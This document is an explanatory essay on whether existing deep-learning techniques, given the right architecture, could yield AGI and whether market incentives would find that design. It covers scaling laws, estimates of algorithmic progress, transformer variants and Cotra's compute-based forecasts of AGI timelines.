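# Whether Current AI Techniques Suffice for AGI Given the Right Architecture, and Whether Incentives Will Find It

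## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build one, and much of the disagreement is about whether today's methods can produce one at all. According to one argument, existing techniques may already be enough, with only the right architecture missing. That architecture would be worth more than almost anything else a company could own, the argument goes, so companies will keep paying clever people to try designs until one works.

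Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Sufficiency: some arrangement of current techniques, affordable on hardware that will exist soon, would be AGI.
2. Recognition: firms and investors see how valuable that arrangement would be.
3. Direction: their money and researchers therefore go into finding it, and not only into larger versions of existing models or into products.
4. Discoverability: a search on that scale finds the arrangement in a reasonable time.

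If all four hold, somebody builds AGI.

Only the sufficiency premise is about what is technically possible. The others concern what people will do and how hard the search is, and they can fail even if sufficiency holds, because a working design can exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a design comes down to twenty independent choices with ten options each. That makes 10^20 combinations, and a laboratory that tested a million of them a day blindly would need about 270 billion years to try them all. Researchers narrow the search by noticing that a half-right design works a little better than a wrong one and building on it. Discoverability therefore depends on whether partial progress produces visible improvements, and a larger reward does not create them. A contributor to the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* makes this point, arguing that a very strong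 mind needs a whole collection of algorithmic ideas and that evolution got its collection from a very rich search with very rich feedback.

Incentives can also steer firms away from the right design. If buying more chips reliably improves the product, a sensible firm buys chips, and the right design can go untried for years. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), accepts that the companies training the most capable models won't risk new paradigms while the current one still turns scale into results. He still defends the conclusion that incentives will find the right design, because he expects that if scaling stalls, those companies will spend "a few months" trying proposals they already have, and one will work. This is the clearest recent version of the argument, but it depends heavily on the estimate of "a few months", for which he offers little direct evidence.

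If sufficiency is false, the argument gives no reason either to expect AGI or to rule it out. No arrangement of current techniques would produce AGI, however much people spent looking for one. Somebody might invent a new technique, and the same incentives would lead people to fund that search, but this is a different claim about a much larger range of possibilities.

The chance that AGI arrives by this route is P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3). With invented values of 80, 95, 70 and 60 percent, the product is about 32 percent, so the conclusion can be less likely than not even when each premise is more likely than not. The overall chance of AGI is at least as high as the product, because other routes exist. The figure has no definite meaning until someone attaches a date to "reasonable time".

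### What counts as AGI

The definition above is close to the one in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND. (Language models drafted most of the text; human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The report defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Restricting the definition to cognitive work leaves out the separate problem of building robots.

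A stricter standard in the same literature is called TED-AI, for "top human-expert dominating AI". Such a system matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. The difference matters a great deal to whether current techniques suffice, because a system that did most office work well but could never learn a new trade might meet the RAND definition but would fail TED-AI.

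Predicted dates also depend on definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues define the first term in two different ways, once as machines that outperform humans at every task and once as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

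### How a language model is made and run

The techniques in question are mostly those used to build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them.

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the layers of a transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In each layer, a step called "attention" determines which earlier tokens are relevant to each token and mixes in information from them. A small network then processes the result at each position. After many such layers, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come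 next.

Pretraining sets the weights. The network receives real text and assigns some probability p to the token that in fact came next. The penalty, or loss, is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, while a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.11. A procedure known as gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and nudges all of them slightly that way. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. Predicting the next token sounds like a trivial exercise, but a network can only do it very well by building up complex internal representations of language, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out. (This Transformer is a news publication, not the network design.)

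The next step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. At first, people mostly rewarded the answers they liked. Developers now increasingly use tasks with answers that a program can check, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs, and training strengthens whatever led the model to a correct answer. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

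Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. In use, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again on the longer text. Current models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a hard question gets more computation than an easy one. Because the weights don't change, anything the model learns during a conversation exists only in that text and is lost with it unless surrounding software saves it.

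### Three meanings of "architecture"

People who say that AGI needs "a new architecture" may have any of three things in mind.

In its narrowest sense, "architecture" means the network architecture, which is how the layers connect, as in the transformer. It can also mean the training method, which covers the objective, the data and the rule for updating the weights. A developer can change the training method without changing the layers, for example by adding reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In its broadest sense, "architecture" means the system architecture, which is everything built around a trained model, such as memory, tools, planning loops and cooperating copies of the model. AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran an LLM in a loop so that it set its own subgoals and searched the web, was an early and rather clumsy example.

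Real proposals don't always fit these distinctions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, advocates a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts that summary, whereas an LLM predicts the next token. This changes both the network and the training objective.

The distinction matters because testing a new network design costs far more than testing a new loop around an existing model. Testing a network design properly means training a model from scratch, and at the largest scale only a few companies can pay for that. Testing a loop takes a programmer and a fee for using the model, which is why Seth Herd, in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), expected individuals and small firms to join the search. Discoverability could therefore be quite plausible for loops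 but doubtful for network designs.

### Four readings of "current technology"

Does current technology suffice for AGI? The answer changes with what the phrase covers.

"Current AI techniques" can mean today's models made larger, with the same design and training. Hardly anyone argues that this would be enough for AGI. Even the forecasters whom Sarma and colleagues label "scaling maximalists" allow for incremental improvements to the algorithms. According to the blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now speaks of a return to an "age of research", doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

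"Current technology" can also mean transformers with new training or new surrounding systems, and opinion is split on whether that is enough. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". Transformer reports that he also puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 percent. Around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, some researchers felt that something more was needed. *AGI, ASI, A*I* notes that developers have since added reasoning models and tool use, both major advances. Whether those researchers were right depends on which meaning we use. If current technology meant a larger GPT-4, they were. If it meant transformers plus whatever one can train into them or attach to them, the additions were already part of current technology, and nothing since has shown that it falls short.

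On a wider reading, "current technology" means neural networks of any design. Alexander asks how far back in the family tree of AI methods one must go to find the common ancestor of LLMs and AGI. He considers it very probable that neural networks will be part of AGI, since people owe their own general intelligence to one, the brain. He places LeCun among those who would keep deep learning (neural networks with many layers) but drop LLMs, whereas the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts the sudden arrival of a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI, different from current LLMs. If that AI were a neural network running on ordinary chips, its arrival would show that neural networks suffice for AGI but LLMs do not.

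The brain is good evidence that some network can achieve general intelligence, but weaker evidence that gradient descent can find the weights or that anyone could afford the computation.

The widest reading includes any program that runs on today's hardware. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a puzzle solver without a neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples in a puzzle. It scored 13.33 percent on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task. They call this on par with the top three scores of 2025, but those came from a private set of puzzles, so the comparison is loose, and 13 percent is far from general intelligence in any case. The result does show that a method without neural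 networks can solve some of these puzzles. For anyone who thinks that the brain's work is computation, and that existing machines could run it at a bearable cost, it is close to certain that current techniques suffice on this reading. But that conclusion is nearly useless for predicting the future, because "any program" includes all the programs nobody has thought of.

A broader reading of "architecture" makes sufficiency easier to believe but discoverability harder to believe, because there is more to search and less experience to guide the search. Someone who cites the human brain to support sufficiency and steady improvements to transformers to support discoverability is using a broad reading for the first premise and a narrow one for the second.

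The version most worth testing is the middle one, which defines current techniques as neural networks trained by gradient descent on data and by reinforcement learning, on today's kinds of chips. It leaves architecture open in all three senses of the word. LeCun's proposals count as current techniques under this definition, but Case and Danger's program does not.

### The dispute over scaling

The argument usually comes up in a larger dispute over whether scaling existing deep learning architectures with more computing power and data will be enough for AGI, or whether AGI requires fundamentally new approaches. Sarma and colleagues call this dispute the capability crux, using "crux" to mean a specific question to which different answers produce different forecasts.

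The "continuation and sufficiency" position starts from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and supporters of the position see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular point. Supporters also expect synthetic data to relieve shortages of text, and they see the range of things large models can do as a sign that training has captured something general about intelligence.

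The "plateau and insufficiency" position covers a wider range of views. Some supporters expect targeted innovations to close the gap, while others think current systems lack basic capacities such as causal reasoning. Supporters can also cite an estimate that the supply of good public text will run out between 2026 and 2032. In the strongest version, current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would.

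The two camps overlap. The optimists' position includes tools, step-by-step reasoning and "incremental architectural improvements", while the pessimists closest to them call for improved architectures and new training methods. Either camp could cite a better memory system for LLMs as support for its view. The argument from incentives is most relevant to this middle ground, because someone can accept that scaling alone falls short and still expect AGI soon if they think the missing design will attract enough money and talent to be found. Sarma and colleagues associate the scaling view with dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s and the "targeted innovations" view with the mid-2030s to the 2040s. Alexander uses the argument from incentives to move the later dates closer to the earlier ones.

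To settle the question, Sarma and colleagues want to see models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, and whether the gains carry over to novel problems, causal inference and long tasks with many steps. The evidence on novel problems has changed quickly since they wrote. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November AI systems helped to produce several results, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. A few days earlier, *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) had described the proof as a claim by an Anthropic mathematician, made with Claude's help, that was still under scrutiny. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concludes that the remaining obstacles to models surpassing people in every field are "domain-specific know-how,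 plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence. Plumbing here means system architecture, so Wang is in effect claiming that existing models would suffice if the systems around them were better.

If the proof stands, it becomes much harder to maintain that these systems only rearrange what they have read. It is weaker evidence of how they would do at most other work. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat. Reinforcement learning also works best when a program can check the results, as it can with a formal proof, line by line, and no such checker exists for running a company or a long biology project.

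## How architecture research differs from scaling

The scaling laws behind the optimists' case also give a precise way to tell scaling from architecture research. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one equation to the results:

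L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the measured losses. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those losses shrink as N and D grow.

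Training compute, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each parameter, it takes roughly two arithmetic operations (FLOP) to process a token and four more to work out how the weights should change.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports these constants for C4, a large body of web text: E is 1.87, A is 521, B is 1,488, and α and β are both 0.353. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, limited size adds 0.078 to the loss and limited data adds 0.077, which brings the total, including E, to about 2.02. With ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, both additions shrink by a third and the loss falls to 1.97. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.2 to 13.9 percent.

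Even a small drop in loss from ten times the compute can matter, because small differences in loss can go with large differences in skill. Hoffmann and colleagues compared their model Chinchilla with Gopher, which took about the same compute to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Using the C4 constants, Gopher's estimated loss is 2.05, barely above Chinchilla's 2.02. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than seven points above Gopher.

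### What a new design can change

Scaling raises N and D and leaves the five constants where they are. Architecture research tries to change the constants.

Lowering A and B is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor, whatever the model's size. On the C4 figures, a design that cut both by a third would help as much as ten times the compute. Raising α or β helps more as the model grows, because it makes the curve steeper.

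The floor E is harder to lower. Hoffmann and colleagues equate it with the inherent unpredictability of natural text. If they are right, no design can get below it while predicting the same text from the same preceding words. But E is a fitted number, so it may also include errors that transformers would make at any size and that a different architecture might avoid. A design can also change the information available to the model, for example by letting it use a much longer stretch of text for each prediction.

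The loss is an average over all tokens, so some improvements barely change it, such as a design that helps only with the rare tokens that depend on text 100,000 words earlier. The equation also describes a model at the end of training, so it leaves out any ability to keep learning while in use.

Researchers usually measure a better design by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old design would need to match the new one. This gain can depend heavily on the size of the model, though people often treat it as a single number.

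Suppose a laboratory tests three new designs against its old one, whose reducible loss (the part above the floor) falls as C^-0.05. The numbers here are invented.

- Design X saves a constant factor of 3.
- Design Y has a reducible loss that falls as C^-0.055, and it ties with the old design at the test size. At k times the test compute, the old design would need k^1.1 to match it, so Y saves a factor of k^0.1.
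- Design Z has the same slope as Y but starts behind. At the test size it does only as well as the old design would with two thirds of the compute.

| Compute relative to the test | Saving from X | Saving from Y | Saving from Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | none | 0.67× (a loss) |
| 58 | 3× | 1.5× | none |
| 1,000 | 3× | 2× | 1.3× |
| 1,000,000 | 3× | 4× | 2.7× |

At the test size, design X looks excellent, Y looks pointless and Z looks like a mistake. Y overtakes X only at about 59,000 times the test compute. A laboratory that ran only one small test would reject the design it would most want for its largest models.

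Testing each design at several sizes and comparing the slopes may not reveal which one scales better, because the differences are small. The reducible losses of Y and the old design diverge by only 1.2 percent over a tenfold range of compute and 3.5 percent over a thousandfold range. Luck and poorly chosen settings can easily hide such differences. Extrapolation adds further errors. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla equation described a full set of runs well, but predicted larger runs from smaller ones less accurately as the gap in compute widened.

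The whole field has made a mistake of this kind. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Most of their runs used small models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and their fixed learning-rate schedule made training on less text look less effective than it was. Other developers followed the advice and trained very large models on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues, who mostly used models with more than 500 million parameters, found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. On the C4 constants, a model with the best balance of size and data could match Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

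Architecture research also needs large amounts of compute, so it cannot simply replace scaling when chips run short. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) warn that limits on compute could prevent people from discovering better algorithms as well as from using them. They also raise the possibility that some designs do worse in small tests but better at scale, as Z does. Such designs would be harder to discover, because discovery depends on visible partial progress.

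The problem is not quite as bad as the table suggests. The transformer, the most successful change of network so far, was ahead in these experiments even in tiny runs of around 10^15 FLOP, where a modern version needed only about an eighth as much compute as the network it replaced. Another improvement of that kind would probably be visible early. The worry is about designs that nobody scaled up because the first test was disappointing, and no one knows how many there are.

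### How much past progress came from design

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the estimate of how quickly methods improved that later work mostly disputes. It fits a modified scaling law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on standard collections of text. Under this law, a model published a year later behaves as though it had somewhat more parameters and data than it really has, and the size of that increase measures the rate of improvement.

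"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, this was equivalent to having about 22,000 times as much compute, while actual computing budgets grew about a millionfold. Scaling accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the performance gains and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent, according to a separate calculation that averages each factor's contribution over different ways of combining them. The transformer alone was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, though the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

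The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. The method also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. It assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, which is false. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, Ho accepts that correcting this assumption might make the growth rate up to nine times slower, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

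For the question of design, it matters more that the 2024 paper's preferred model assumes each year's progress is a constant saving at every size, like design X. Ho and his co-authors also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, and those fitted the data nearly as well. They therefore could not tell from the historical record whether progress had come from many constant savings or from a few steeper slopes.

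Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer, replaced its refinements one at a time with older choices, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most refinements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted factor of 21.7 over the older kind of network, but all the changes together gave 7.9. Even with generous allowances from other studies for better data and other improvements, the total at small scale stayed below 100, so these improvements could not account for the full factor of 22,000.

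Their explanation is that the transformer has a steeper slope, meaning that its loss falls faster as compute grows. The team trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard language network before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times to reach a lower one. A transformer with four of its later refinements removed had almost the same slope as a modern one. The team extrapolated these results to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers multiplied compute efficiency by 352 and the correction of Kaplan's advice multiplied it by another 3.7, out of a total gain of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, those two changes account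 for 88 percent of the gain, and the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent.

Unlike the historical estimates, this is direct experimental evidence, but the largest numbers rest on a very long extrapolation. Ho points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the budgets at issue. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, so moderate changes in the analysis can halve it. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The qualitative finding that the transformer's lead grew with compute across the tested range is much better supported than the factor of 352.

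A steeper slope also makes the measured "rate of algorithmic progress" depend on the baseline. If a company trains the same design every year with more compute, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year on the figures of Gundlach and colleagues, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer doesn't grow at all. Part of what earlier studies counted as a series of new ideas may therefore have been the growing benefit of one old idea as budgets rose. Those who could afford the largest runs gained most. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also draws this conclusion from the result.

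*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, attributes efficiency gains of 3 to 6 times a year largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues count against this explanation for network design, because the small changes had weak effects that overlapped when combined. The explanation may well be right for everything else that goes into a model, since Gundlach and colleagues did not test data selection and left out reinforcement learning.

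Better data could be the largest part of algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that recent models such as Qwen3 were trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while older models such as Llama 2 were trained mostly on random web pages. On this view, newer models do better on tests largely because their developers chose better training data.

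Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data with the gains from better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a representative published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of the two. In runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes were worth a factor of 3.7. The transformer already existed in 2019, so the comparison covers only refinements to it. Small runs would also miss any gain that appears only at scale, and small models probably benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text.

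Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They argue that much of it made larger amounts of compute usable. Big networks tend to become unstable in training, run out of memory or take far too long to train. Changes that prevent these problems save little compute in a small test, but the large run might not have happened without them. For that kind of work, there is little difference between architecture research and scaling.

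The newest of the broad statistical estimates, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025), combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It used three families of Llama models, Meta's openly released LLMs, to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms and data. On the central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year, but the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Much of the uncertainty comes from estimating how capability rises with compute. Two of the Llama families imply a factor of 4 to 5 a year and the third implies 20, with a wide interval around each figure. The method also assumes that the reduction in compute is the same at every size, because the data were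 too limited to test anything else.

In his later essay, Ho raises his best guess for efficiency gains to tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times, after accounting for post-training. He cautions that this guess could easily change. He also notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly gains would make the later model about a million times more efficient, even though the two networks look fairly similar. He thinks data and scale-dependent gains help explain how so large a gain could occur between such similar networks, but may not fully explain it.

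These estimates give mixed support to the search for a new architecture. If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, one change of architecture can contribute more than a decade of small refinements combined, so finding another could bring large gains. But the field produced only one such change between 2012 and 2023, which makes Alexander's "a few months" seem optimistic, although far fewer people were searching in 2017, with far less money.

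*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers developed algorithms suited to large amounts of compute because compute was growing, which may also explain why the one big success favoured large scale. If chips became scarce, researchers might turn to designs that get more from less compute. Another possible explanation is that good algorithms inherently need scale. The paper illustrates this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute increases. Past data cannot easily separate the two explanations, because compute grew throughout.

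### The designs now in use

Developers are still changing the transformer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how LLMs work, had 45 entries in his gallery of designs when he published *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*. Most of the prominent changes are meant to reduce one of two resource requirements.

One is the compute needed to use every parameter for every token. An ordinary transformer has one small network after attention in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In terms of the scaling law, this increases N without a proportional increase in compute.

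*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) reports that over 60 percent of the leading models released in 2025 were mixtures of experts, and calls the method arguably the biggest practical advance since the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on other studies, credit it with only a twofold gain in training efficiency. Both could be right, because running only some of the experts at a time also saves compute when the model is used, and measures of training efficiency don't include that saving.

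The other demand on computing resources is attention, which compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model must also keep information about all the earlier tokens in memory. Dubach puts this at about 320 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model reading a million tokens. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives this computation and memory use as the reason for the interest in more efficient mechanisms.

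Sparse attention makes fewer comparisons between tokens. In DeepSeek's V3.2, the model learns which earlier tokens it can ignore, as *The Post-Transformer Era* explains. Linear attention and state-space layers, of which Mamba is the best-known example, replace these comparisons with a fixed-size summary of everything read so far, which they update with each new token. This is similar to how an LSTM works, but in a form that suits parallel chips. Doubling the length of the text then only doubles the computation, but a fixed-size summary must eventually lose details that the model may need later.

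Hybrids combine the two, with many layers that need little compute and a few layers of full attention that look up exact details. Jamba, from the Israeli company AI21, has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has three linear-attention layers for each layer of full attention. According to Dubach, Jamba handles 256,000 tokens and produces text three times as fast as Mixtral, a comparable mixture of experts.

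So far, these changes have mostly let models do the same things with less compute, rather than given them new abilities. *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, compares the institute's strongest 7-billion-parameter transformer with its own hybrid and reports that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. That is a good result for a more efficient design, but it isn't a new ability. A study summarized in PulseAugur's *New research rethinks efficient attention in hybrid AI architectures* found that the choice of efficient layer mainly affected how quickly a hybrid learned to use long texts. With enough training, the different hybrids reached about the same level, and their full-attention layers did the long-distance retrieval. Consistent with this, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) substantially improved one hybrid's handling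 of long texts by removing the position signals from its full-attention layers alone.

Diffusion language models are a more radical departure and may be an exception. They start with scrambled or masked text and repair all of it over several passes, whereas a standard LLM writes from left to right. Dubach reports that LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, matches a Llama model of the same size and beats the much larger GPT-4o at recalling material in reverse order, a known weakness of left-to-right models. This is a real but narrow difference in ability. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the best model size and amount of data grow with compute at similar rates for both types, although diffusion models need 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's rule prescribes.

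In practice, lowering the cost of a task can also give a model a new ability. If a model could read a company's entire code base only at a price nobody would pay, it doesn't have that ability in any useful sense. More efficient attention also makes it affordable to run a model for longer on a hard problem. If an argument requires AGI to run on affordable hardware, a large enough saving can determine whether that requirement is met.

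Dubach makes the bolder claim that mathematicians have proved that the transformer has a ceiling, but the proofs he cites don't establish a ceiling on intelligence. One shows that exact attention must take quadratic time unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, which limits its speed. Another shows that any calibrated language model (one whose stated probabilities match real frequencies) must sometimes make things up, so changing the network would not avoid the problem. A third shows that no mechanism that takes less than quadratic time can do certain tasks that attention can, which counts in the transformer's favour and helps to explain why developers keep a few full-attention layers.

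### The wager on the transformer

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has told students he would bet that somebody will find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. On a related question, the researcher Jonathan Frankle has bet another researcher, Sasha Rush, that "a Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027.

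With less than three months to go, Frankle looks likely to win. Dubach cites a survey that found only transformers among the top ten models on every major benchmark. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) covers much the same question. In October 2025, the 19 forecasters who had answered it put the probability at 98 percent, up from 90 percent that February. Traders on Manifold's play-money market *Is attention all you need?* were less sure, with a price of 64 percent in April 2026, up from 56 percent the previous August.

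Part of the gap may come from the word "Transformer-like". One commenter on Manifold asked how hybrids such as Jamba would count, and the proposition does not settle it. If a model with one attention layer in eight counts as transformer-like, Frankle could win even though most of the network had changed. His victory would show that nothing entirely different had taken the lead by the deadline. That would be some evidence that better networks are hard to find, but weaker evidence that none exist, because companies may not have looked very hard. One trader who had bet against the transformer sold their position because they expected researchers to mostly abandon architecture search and work on better reinforcement learning.

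## What it would mean for current techniques to suffice

Since researchers can express a better design as a multiple of compute, they can also express the sufficiency premise as the amount of training compute AGI would need if developers had only today's ideas. Sufficiency is very plausible if that amount is ten times what the largest companies use now, but if it is a trillion times, current techniques suffice only in a sense that doesn't matter in practice.

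### Counting computation in the brain

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known estimate in 2020, in a draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She estimated when we might get "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This term is defined by impact rather than skill, but later forecasters have used her numbers for AGI too. She asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and when someone could afford that much.

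Nobody could measure the requirement directly, so Cotra estimated it from the brain's computation. Relying heavily on a study by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, she put that computation at 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP per second, with a middle estimate of 10^15 and a long tail of higher values. She raised the middle estimate tenfold, to 10^16, because she thought the algorithms of 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain. A network that performs 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and scaling laws suggested that training it would take about 10^13 examples. If each example lasts a second, training takes 10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 FLOP. Cotra used ranges rather than single numbers, and her central estimate was closer to 10^30.

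A second may be far too short. Cotra calls the length of an example the "effective horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take a year for one that runs a research project. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), so this one unknown spreads her estimate over nine orders of magnitude.

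Epoch AI, in a 2022 guide to the report, gives these central estimates for her six "anchors":

| Anchor | What it assumes | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32, plus an allowance for worse design | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within 1,000 seconds | 10^32 |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 |
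| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after a million to a billion seconds | 10^37 |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 |

Cotra assigned 65 percent of her probability to the three anchors based on brain-sized networks, 10 percent each to the genome and evolution anchors, and 5 percent to the lifetime anchor. She reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

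The allowance for worse algorithms is a weak step. Cotra based it partly on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whose objection appears in *Open Thread 422*, points out that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning in 2020. They would have produced much the same allowance twenty years earlier or later. This is a serious problem because an estimate of what today's ideas can do should depend on what those ideas are.

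To turn a computation requirement into a date, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on a single training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, this gave a median date of 2052 and a 15 percent chance by 2036.

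### New ideas as extra compute

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) extended Cotra's model using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain from better algorithms since 2020. The arithmetic is the same whether a better architecture raises the compute available or lowers the compute required.

Davidson assumes that, with enough compute and two to five years to experiment with it, experts in 2020 could have trained a system that does practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In his model, new ideas can therefore only reduce the compute needed for AGI. He kept Cotra's distribution for how much compute would have been enough in 2020, but he also allowed for higher spending and for AI systems that speed up research before they can do all of it. His median date was 2043, ten years earlier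 than hers.

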